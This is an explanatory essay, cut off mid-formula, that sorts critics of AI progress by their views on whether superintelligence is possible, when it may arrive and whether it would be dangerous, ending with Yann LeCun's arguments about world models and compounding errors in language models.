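# Critics of AI progress: later timelines, safeguards, and the rarer claim that superintelligence is impossible

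## What do people disagree about when they disagree about superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field of thought. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that many of the largest AI organisations, including their own, Google DeepMind, aim to build human-level AI within the next decade. People who doubt the companies' forecasts or object to their plans are usually called "AI sceptics", although they often disagree with one another. Some expect superintelligence in a century, others expect it soon and want nobody to build it yet, and a few think no machine could ever achieve it.

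People disagree about at least four questions: whether anyone can build a superintelligence, when someone will, whether it would be dangerous, and what people should do now. Answering one of them settles less about the others than people in the public debate tend to suggest.

### The terms

The idea of superintelligence predates the word. In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That phrase now refers to any feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast. People disagree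 separately about whether such a loop would keep accelerating or stall.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" as any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition that Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. This excludes systems that excel in only a few domains. *AI as IA* (2025) describes Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi, as only narrow superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but held that they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

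Bostrom's definition also leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. Proving that computers cannot be conscious would therefore not prove that they cannot be superintelligent in his sense.

Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving the word for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition well before it met this one, so two people with identical expectations about machines could give quite different dates for "superintelligence". It is also disputable whether minds can be compared this way at all. Müller (2025), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that Bostrom seems to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, as if every mind could be ranked on a single scale. The 2014 definition probably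 doesn't depend on that assumption, since it requires only much better performance in nearly every field. But it leaves unclear whether a machine would qualify if it were brilliant at most things and hopeless at several that people care about.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Definitions vary more here. Genewein and colleagues mean the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure it with the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. On their scale, where 100% is AGI, GPT-4 from 2023 scored 27% and GPT-5 from 2025 scored 57%. (Both models are now long out of date.)

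*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AGI had already arrived against five families of definition. The claim passed if AGI means good performance on tasks. It failed if AGI means a certain psychometric profile, a certain level on a capability scale, or efficiency at learning new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be judged without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution. Still, a date for AGI tells a listener very little unless the speaker defines AGI.

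Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text. The developers then train them further, give them extra computing time to work on hard problems before answering, and connect them to software they can use to act.

By December 2026, AI systems can do a good deal that sceptics have to reckon with. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the length of software task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has ported a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the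 Riemann hypothesis. AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. Genewein and colleagues nonetheless consider current models "not yet general enough" for AGI.

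In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which some level of AI arrives. People often quote only the median, which leaves out most of the distribution. In early 2026, for example, the post *METR Time Horizons* referred to a median of three years to AGI, meaning a 50% chance within three years, with the other 50% spread over everything later. Müller and Bostrom, who polled experts in 2012 and 2013, asked for three points on the distribution, the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for the 50% point was 2081, some forty years after the median, because a guess can be very late but cannot be earlier than the date of the poll.

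Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Müller notes that some writers restrict the discussion to extinction, while others include any large risk to the species. Comparing two people's estimates therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

### Four questions that people run together

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, answered all four questions. He assumed that people could build an ultraintelligent machine, and thought it more probable than not that they would do so within the twentieth century. He added a proviso about danger, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He wanted the machine built early because he believed that human survival depended on it.

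The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good had expected, which is a reason to trust his other judgements a little less. But the missed date does not show that such a machine is impossible, or whether it would be docile.

Vinge ran the questions together more tightly. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, where the Singularity is the break in history that greater-than-human intelligence would bring. He argued that any government that forbade such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. On this view, governments can decide nothing except perhaps the starting conditions. The competitive pressure is real, but it doesn't make arrival inevitable. A possible project can still wait centuries for an idea or for money, and governments might agree to hold it back. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) contrast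 Vinge's certainty with a more modest argument Bostrom made in 2009, that a transformed human future is likely but depends on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, neither of which anyone can guarantee.

Someone who says that LLMs will never become superintelligent is making a claim about one route to superintelligence. If another route exists, the claim may affect when superintelligence arrives, but not whether it is possible. To argue that superintelligence is impossible, a critic has to rule out every machine that anyone could ever build, which is much harder.

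Whether superintelligence would be dangerous is also a separate question from when it will arrive. A person can expect it by 2030 and think it will be harmless, or expect it in 2130 and think it will kill everyone. Another question is how much it would change society. Fisher and Severini point out that whether AGI will transform society comes logically before whether the transformation will be good or bad, and that the second, more alarming question usually gets the attention. In their example, the Center for AI Safety published a statement in May 2023, signed by many prominent researchers, that warned of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the scientists' alarm in proposing steps towards global governance. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as the uniform assessment of experts, when experts were divided over the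 danger and over whether AGI would be transformative at all.

What to do now depends on all of this, and also on what safeguards cost and how much risk people will accept, but people can decide without agreeing on a date. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Scott Alexander quotes an argument by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, that doesn't mention one: AI is likely to succeed, and unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits, so what can we do now to improve the odds? Alexander also found that the sceptics of the time kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that calls to ban AI research were foolish. He agreed with both, and said that the leaders of the movement to reduce AI risk did too. The first point is weaker now, and some people do call for a halt. The episode is still a useful warning, because the two sides in the press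 coverage were largely answering different questions.

### How two critics can agree on 1% and mean different things

A formula helps to keep possibility, date and danger apart:

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(possible) × P(built by T, if possible) × P(catastrophe, if built by T)

Each factor is conditional on the previous one, because people can build a superintelligence only if it is possible, and it can cause a catastrophe only once it exists. Multiplying the three gives the probability that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe by year T. The formula leaves out the serious harm that weaker AI can also do.

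Suppose critic A is certain that superintelligence is possible, but sees a 10% chance that it arrives by year T and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Critic B sees only a 5% chance that it is possible, but an 80% chance that it arrives by T if it is possible, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 1% (1.0 × 0.1 × 0.1 for A and 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.25 for B), so a survey that collected only this final figure would miss their disagreement.

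Now suppose AI makes a sudden advance, say by running whole research projects without help. Suppose both critics think such an advance had a 60% chance of happening by now if superintelligence will arrive by T, and a 10% chance if it is possible but will come later.

A initially gave early arrival a probability of 0.1 and later arrival 0.9. Multiplying each by the probability of the advance in that scenario gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability of early arrival is now 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%. A's estimate of catastrophe rises from 1% to 4%, entirely because A now expects superintelligence to arrive sooner.

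B also needs to estimate how likely the advance was if superintelligence is impossible. B may have always expected machines to become superb researchers but fall short of superintelligence for some other reason. If B therefore puts that chance at 50%, the advance is no evidence about whether superintelligence is possible, because B's other figures also imply a 50% chance of the advance if it is possible (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). B's probability that superintelligence is possible stays at 5%, and the estimate of catastrophe rises slightly, to 1.2%. But perhaps B's case rested on the claim that machines could never do original research, so that the advance had only a 1% chance. The advance then undermines that case so badly that B's probability that superintelligence is possible rises from 5% to about 72%, and the estimate of catastrophe to about 17%, far above A's.

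| | Possible | Built by T, if possible | Catastrophe, if built by T | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the advance | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| A, after it | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4% |
| B, before the advance | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1% |
| B, after an advance that B's argument allowed | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| B, after an advance that B's argument ruled out | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 17% |

So the same news should change A's view moderately, but it should change B's view a great deal if B's argument ruled out what happened, and hardly at all if it didn't. B should say beforehand what the argument rules out. A critic who decides only after each advance that the argument allowed it is no longer treating evidence as a test of the argument.

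Holding the chance of catastrophe fixed in this example is a simplification. If superintelligence came sooner than A expected, researchers would have had less time to make it safe, and A might raise that 10% as well.

A and B also differ in how their estimates change with T. If T moves from, say, 2040 to several centuries from now, A's estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives approaches 100%, and A's estimate of the risk rises from 1% towards 10%. B's estimate of the risk cannot exceed 1.25% (0.05 × 1.0 × 0.25) unless B changes their mind about whether superintelligence is possible. Most of the danger that A sees therefore lies after 2040, which gives A a reason to fund safeguards now if they take decades to develop. B has much less reason to do so, although both gave the same answer in the survey.

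## What are the main positions, and how can a critic be placed in one?

In the spring of 2015, several magazines and blogs reported that real AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. They kept quoting the same few people, chiefly Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that May with a list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. It included only prominent AI researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both.

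Besides Stuart Russell, the list included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning; and the theorists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. Alexander added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The list showed that some serious researchers had thought about superintelligence, but it was poor evidence of how many feared it, because people could be included just for expecting it soon. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher in Chicago, expected early AGI to be safe and thought people could use it to test ways of keeping later systems friendly.

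Alexander didn't think the two sides were far apart, since both considered human-level AI distant and bans foolish. He wrote that their remaining disagreement was "about when we should start preparing". He had some evidence that the sides weren't divided by when they expected human-level AI. Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who both led institutes devoted to AI risk, expected it later than the scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey did. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on making superintelligence safe, compiled a collection of predictions in which his own date was the latest.

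He also quoted the sceptics. LeCun had described questions about the singularity as so remote that one could write science fiction about them. Asked to clarify, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He compared this to the bioethics panels that met before genetic engineering was widely used. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research told an interviewer that expecting an automated receptionist to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of such scenarios made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive".

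These are the sceptics at their most conciliatory. Alexander acknowledged that people still differed seriously over how fast to act, and much depended on whether AI would improve gradually or in a sudden burst that left no time to prepare. His reading still caught on, and Krakovna (2015) endorsed it within days in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. When a think tank called people worried about AI risk Luddites, the institute replied in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research".

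That part of the 2015 picture no longer holds. In 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) lists Russell, Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among its signatories. The pause never happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study existential risk from AI, objected that a pause was not enough and that everyone should shut the work down. In October, 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that even the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had voiced fears about losing control of AI, and that talk of slowing development had followed. LeCun, speaking in Seoul, opposed slowing down. People now disagree about whether to stop, so a classification that ignores this question will group opponents together.

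### How later authors have sorted the critics

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sorts views by two questions: when will human-level AGI arrive, if ever, and will it be good for humanity? "Digital utopians", such as Google's co-founder Larry Page, expect it within about twenty to a hundred years and are nearly certain it will be good. "Techno-skeptics", such as Ng, think it is hundreds of years off and so see no point in worrying about it now. The "beneficial-AI movement", with Russell as its model, thinks a good outcome is possible but people have to work for it. "Luddites" are convinced the outcome will be bad and oppose AI.

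Two questions are better than one because they show how Page and Ng could both be unworried while agreeing on almost nothing else. They also divide Alexander's list of researchers who took superintelligence seriously, since Tegmark counts two of them, Sutton and Moravec, as digital utopians.

But Tegmark's scheme is now dated. A critic who now says "twenty years, not three" is predicting as short a timeline as many of his utopians did in 2017, and a far shorter one than his techno-sceptics did. The scheme also has no way to separate people who say "never" from those who say "not for centuries". And Tegmark left the Luddites out of the three schools he presented as deserving to be taken seriously, which leaves little room for a researcher who likes technology in general but wants this kind stopped.

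Amadori and colleagues sort people by what they think advanced AI will do to the world, whereas Tegmark asked about dates and outcomes. The "dominance doctrine" is the view that whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" is the view that humanity will lose control of it and probably die out. The "replacement doctrine" is the view that AI will take over many human tasks but leave states and economies recognisable, without causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

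This classification is useful for policy, because the doctrines imply that a government should either win a race, prevent one, or treat AI as ordinary competition between industries. It is less useful for telling critics apart. The replacement doctrine covers LeCun, who thinks today's methods will not reach AGI, but also essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predict dramatic progress within a few years. Amodei fits all three doctrines, since he has also written about democracies staying ahead in an AI race and has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%. Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts hedge in this way. They also describe the replacement view as holding that AI will not produce scientific breakthroughs on its own, which is much harder to maintain after the Riemann proof. Someone can give up that claim and still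 expect society to change slowly.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts objections instead of people. It divides about three dozen objections to worrying about AI into six groups. "Too Far" is in the group about priorities, while "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Self-Improvement is Impossible" are separate entries in the group about technical matters. It is right to separate these three objections, because each needs a different reply. Yampolskiy also distinguishes between "AI risk deniers", who dismiss even the dangers of existing systems, "AI risk skeptics", who doubt the risk from future superintelligence, and "AI safety skeptics", who accept the risk but doubt that anyone can make AI safe. People in the last group can be more frightened of AI than the people they disagree with.

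Yampolskiy wrote as an advocate, though, and modelled his vocabulary on that of climate-change denial, which presumes a scientific consensus for the critics to deny. He pointed to open letters with thousands of signatures, but he listed the observation that most AI researchers are not worried as a biased objection. In the discussion thread *Roman Yampolskiy posted a preprint for "AI Risk Skepticism"*, a reader complained that he trusted consensus only when it agreed with him. The complaint seems fair. The sequel, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), goes further and groups objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "Something is Impossible Illusion". It is a good index of what critics have said, but it has an obvious defect as a classification because it has no category for a critic who turns out to be right.

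*Taxonomy of AI Risk Counterarguments*, a forum post that appears to be anonymous, sorts critics more neutrally. It first separates people who think superintelligence is not coming from people who think it would be unable to take over the world, would not want to, would be controllable in time, or would be a worthy successor. It then splits "not coming" into "fundamentally impossible" and "very, very far away", and puts the view that intelligence is not a coherent concept under "fundamentally impossible". Each entry has to be a complete reason not to worry, so the post leaves out people who expect superintelligence in sixty years and are already worried about it.

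Fisher and Severini asked what people assume about technology and history, and distinguished "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. Sceptics can be weak or strong. Weak sceptics make the same kind of long-range forecast as their opponents but use a different curve. For instance, the inventor Ray Kurzweil sees technology growing exponentially towards a singularity in the mid-2040s, while the forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve, which will flatten. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the flattening will take. Strong sceptics doubt that such forecasts mean anything, or think that nobody should prioritise them. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

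The positions depend on three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence can exist and people would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating, continue at a steady rate, or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of them. That is a bit too strong for whether such an intelligence can exist, since a machine that did everything people do would settle a good part of that question. But the three questions do identify critics whom the other schemes overlook, those who think nobody knows the answers.

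The problem is that strong scepticism groups Acemoglu with the philosopher John Searle, who, on Fisher and Severini's reading, holds that machines cannot be intelligent because intelligence is a product of biology. Searle's claim would still apply in a thousand years, whereas Acemoglu declines to guess about the next twenty. Fisher and Severini also set aside whether AGI would be good or bad, so they count both someone racing to build superintelligence and someone trying to outlaw it as transformationalists.

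The philosopher Dan Williams made the most recent attempt to classify the positions, in the week of the Riemann proof. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Williams himself leans towards "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever brains do, but doubts the speed and scale of the changes that the superintelligence perspective predicts. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics. He also says that none of their arguments is conclusive, so they have to allow that the other side may be right.

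Separating the direction of AI progress from its speed is probably the most helpful distinction in this literature, and it explains how somebody can accept most of what the companies say about AI and still be their critic. But the word "responsible" both describes a view and expresses approval of it. The sceptics Williams excludes from the label include those who call language models "stochastic parrots" and those who predict that deep learning will "hit a wall". These are different claims, and either could be wrong without the other. His scheme also deals with what people think will happen and covers little of what they want done.

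### Five positions

The table below uses the distinctions that remain from these schemes. It covers only critics, so it leaves out Larry Page and people who want their own country to build superintelligence first.

| Position | Core claim | What would count against it | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and dangerous | Superintelligence will probably arrive within years, and nobody knows how to control it | AI does most AI research and progress still doesn't speed up, or control methods keep working on systems that outperform their makers | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
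| Possible and needing safeguards whatever the date | People should not build it until they have ways to keep it safe, and should start on those now | Good safeguards prove quick and cheap to add at the last moment, or early safety work proves useless for later systems | Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio |
| Possible but later | Machines can get there, but only after further breakthroughs or much more time than the companies say | Current methods, scaled up, do what the critic said would need a new idea | Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus |
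| Possible but controllable or mild in effect | People will stay in control, or society will absorb even very capable AI gradually | An AI escapes control and its developers cannot reverse it, or the whole economy changes within a few years | Arvind Narayanan, Yann LeCun |
| Impossible or meaningless | No machine could be superintelligent, or the word describes nothing | One machine outdoes the best people in nearly every field, and people with rival definitions agree that it does | John Searle, as Fisher and Severini read him |

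People in the first two rows are safeguard critics, who accept that superintelligence is possible and demand limits, oversight or a halt before anyone builds it. Those in the third row are later-timeline critics, and those in the last row claim that superintelligence is impossible.

Some rows are easier to test than others. A later-timeline critic who names a missing ability can be proved wrong within months. The second row depends partly on how much risk a person finds acceptable, which no experiment can decide. Evidence can weaken the case for early safeguards, for example by showing that they do no good, but two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a 1% risk justifies a ten-year delay.

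### Rules for placing people

A critic who rejects large language models may still think machine intelligence is possible. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that LeCun considers these models a dead end. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on "world models" instead. Since he is trying to build a better kind of AI, he presumably doesn't think machine intelligence is impossible.

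Readers often misplace critics by relying on titles. The first point in computer scientist Cal Newport's post *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* is that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI. That claim is about two companies and the kind of system they build, so by itself it places Newport in the third row of the table, although his title sounds like the fifth and last.

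Readers can also mistake a confident forecast for a claim that superintelligence is impossible. In 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark that superhuman AGI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime. Asked whether he meant 99% sure, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%." His claim covers only Tegmark's lifetime, so it allows for superintelligence in the following century.

A critic can also deny an intelligence explosion and still accept that superintelligence is possible. Machines could pass people slowly, one field after another, with humans doing much of the work. Hutter, who is on Alexander's 2015 list, thought that a society of software minds would necessarily speed up as computers did, but that its intelligence might not explode. He still thought it could end up as a society of maximally intelligent individuals. In 2009 a panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers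 reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", which Yampolskiy quotes as an example of the view he opposes. McAllester, who chaired the panel's group on long-term control, reportedly told another participant that machines would certainly out-think people eventually.

Rejecting an intelligence explosion makes the fourth position easier to hold, because gradual progress gives people more chances to notice a problem and fix it. According to 박, LeCun made this connection in Seoul, saying that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so an AI with superpowers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. But how reassuring this is depends on how long gradual progress takes. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out that even a slow takeoff might last only ten or twenty years, which is not long for rewriting laws and institutions.

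One person may hold two positions. The second and third are easy to combine, since a critic can expect superintelligence in fifty years and want work on safeguards to begin now because the work could take that long. LeCun's 2015 remarks about precautions came close to this, though he was in no hurry. The third and fourth can also be combined. Someone may also hold weaker versions of several views. A person who thinks superintelligence is fairly far off, fairly easy to control and fairly limited in what it could do may be as unworried as someone who is certain of just one of these. With such people, it is useful to ask which belief they would have to drop before they began to worry.

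The fifth position combines less well with the others, since nobody can consistently call something impossible and also give it a date. But most people have degrees of belief, so it is reasonable to place someone like critic B, from the earlier example, in the last row, as long as the 5% is stated too.

A critic can be silent about superintelligence without denying that it is possible. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes himself as a "skeptical realist" who looks at what systems can do and how people use them rather than at how people imagine they might use them someday. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the harms of present-day AI, has questioned how much attention existential risk deserves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three arguments from the popular media, which are that the topic distracts from current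 harms, that human failings are the real source of danger, and that people would have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. Critics can make any of these arguments without saying whether or when a machine could be superintelligent. They may fit the fourth row if they expect the interventions to work, but often they can't be placed in any row until somebody asks for their view on superintelligence.

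### Five well-known critics

LeCun belongs in the third and fourth rows. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun joked in response that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). He was denying that superintelligence is already here, not that it is possible. In October he said he had no worries about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), and in Seoul that month he said that with proper safety standards AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft.

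Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, goes in the third row because of two claims about methods. He is best known for claiming in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and Amadori and colleagues cite him among those who think AGI needs major scientific breakthroughs.

Narayanan is in the fourth row because he argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, even if its abilities grow quickly. He can therefore concede a lot about what AI can do without changing his position, so a mathematical proof produced by AI is weak evidence against it.

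Bengio is in the second row and, since at least 2023, also in the first. That year he signed the call for a moratorium and the statement on extinction risk, and Amadori and colleagues cite him for the view that superintelligence may well come soon. In 2015, LeCun cited him for the view that there was "quite a bit of time".

Emily Bender, a linguist, is the hardest of the five to place. She co-wrote the 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to statistical patterns without reference to meaning. That claim is about language models, so by itself it would put her in the third row or outside the table. Placing her in the fifth row would require a statement from her that no machine of any design could understand anything, or that "intelligence" is not a quantity a machine could have more of.

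## Why do some critics think today's methods will not reach superintelligence?

Critics who expect superintelligence to come later usually think today's systems lack something that more data and computing power won't supply. Many AI researchers express the same doubt in polls. The critics disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks it is a grasp of the physical world, and Gary Marcus thinks it is the explicit use of symbols. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of reasoning tests, thinks it is the ability to learn new things efficiently.

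Some of these worries go back at least to *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies behind the field's long history of overconfidence. Researchers treated success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. They assumed that tasks that are easy for people would be easy for machines. They gave programs and tests flattering names, such as "reading comprehension", and then took the names as accurate descriptions. They also supposed that intelligence sits entirely in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body. Mitchell was explaining why forecasts fail and didn't claim to have proved that any method has a limit, though LeCun came closer to claiming that.

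### LeCun on what a child sees

LeCun compares what a language model reads with what a small child sees. IT Home (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported his latest version of the calculation on 30 November. Developers train a typical LLM on about 20 trillion tokens, the word-sized pieces into which they cut text. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion. Each token takes about 3 bytes to store, so:

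20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

LeCun rounds this up to 100. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need at least 150,000 years to finish it.

A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain, so:

57.6 million seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

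LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it shows that the child and the model have received about the same number of bytes, so the number of bytes can't explain why the child is better at guessing what happens to a cup pushed off a table. His argument therefore depends on a difference in the kind of data. He claims that text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, so a model trained only on text lacks a solid intuition for physics, cause and space.

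Bytes are a poor measure of learning. One moment of vision is almost identical to the next, so most of the child's 115 terabytes repeats what came just before. Text repeats less, because people mostly write things down for others who don't know them yet. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn how objects behave. LeCun could answer that the repetition is useful because it shows what stays the same when everything else moves. That may well be true, but it concerns the structure of the data rather than the amount.

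His conclusion also applies only to text, but the leading models no longer learn from text alone. Developers also train them on images and video, and by trial and error, in which a model attempts a task and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed. The amount of video needed is not an obstacle, since 16,000 hours is less than two years of continuous footage.

LeCun has a better argument about video in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google. An LLM predicts the next word by giving a probability to every possible word, which is feasible because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because most of the detail in the next frame isn't in the earlier ones. Many researchers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating the squares like words, but LeCun says "it doesn't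 work that well".

LeCun's alternative is to predict a summary of what comes next and leave out the details. He thinks much of science consists of finding such summaries. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules. In the design he favours, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one neural network turns what a camera records into a summary, and a second network predicts the next summary instead of the next image. Because the two networks train together, the first can end up producing the same summary for everything. The second would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing, so the designers have to prevent this.

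A "world model", in LeCun's sense, takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that follows. A robot with a good world model could compare several sequences of actions before moving and choose one that led to the result its user wanted, even in a situation its makers had never thought of. LeCun says that a pure LLM can't plan this way and needs training for every situation it may encounter. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, according to Brown University (2026). In a lecture there in the spring, he said the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". Both he and the LLM companies have a financial stake in their views.

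"AI has been using world models since the 1950s", Stuart Russell told IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* while LeCun was still at Meta. That is a fair complaint about credit, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can learn a good world model from video, which is the difficult part. The test will be whether AMI's systems can do things that systems built on LLMs cannot.

LeCun understates what LLMs can do. In July he said that they are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as industrial video, and French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he blamed this for the absence of fully self-driving cars and household robots. But in November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) included results from a new test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2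 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. These scores are hard to reconcile with "useless", though they don't show that household robots are close, since the test is an early version and the firm is already adding harder tasks.

In Seoul in October, 박 reports, LeCun said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. He had explained to Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so developers in those two fields can set up a system to grade itself. In most other fields, he said, people have to grade the answers, which gets "ridiculously expensive" because there is no end to the questions.

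This exception means that a system can do original work in at least one demanding field without having learned about the world as a child does. Since AI research consists largely of writing software, a method that excelled only at mathematics and programming might still speed up the search for whatever LeCun thinks is missing.

### LeCun on errors that pile up

LeCun's other calculation is about long answers. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that each token goes wrong with probability e, and that a single wrong token ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability:

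P(success) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, this is about 37% for n = 100 and about 0.004% for n = 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits the argument to LeCun, among others, and notes that people have used it to predict a firm limit on what such models can do.

The formula treats errors as independent, so its estimate of flawless answers can be far too low if errors cluster. Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong on average, but all the errors fall in one answer out of ten, in which 10% of the tokens are wrong. Then 90% of the 100-token answers are flawless, compared with the 37% the formula gives.

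*Beyond Exponential Decay* gives another reason for the success of long answers. Most tokens are nearly certain given what came before, and the risk lies in a small number of key tokens where the answer could go in different directions. With k key tokens, the formula becomes:

P(success) = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

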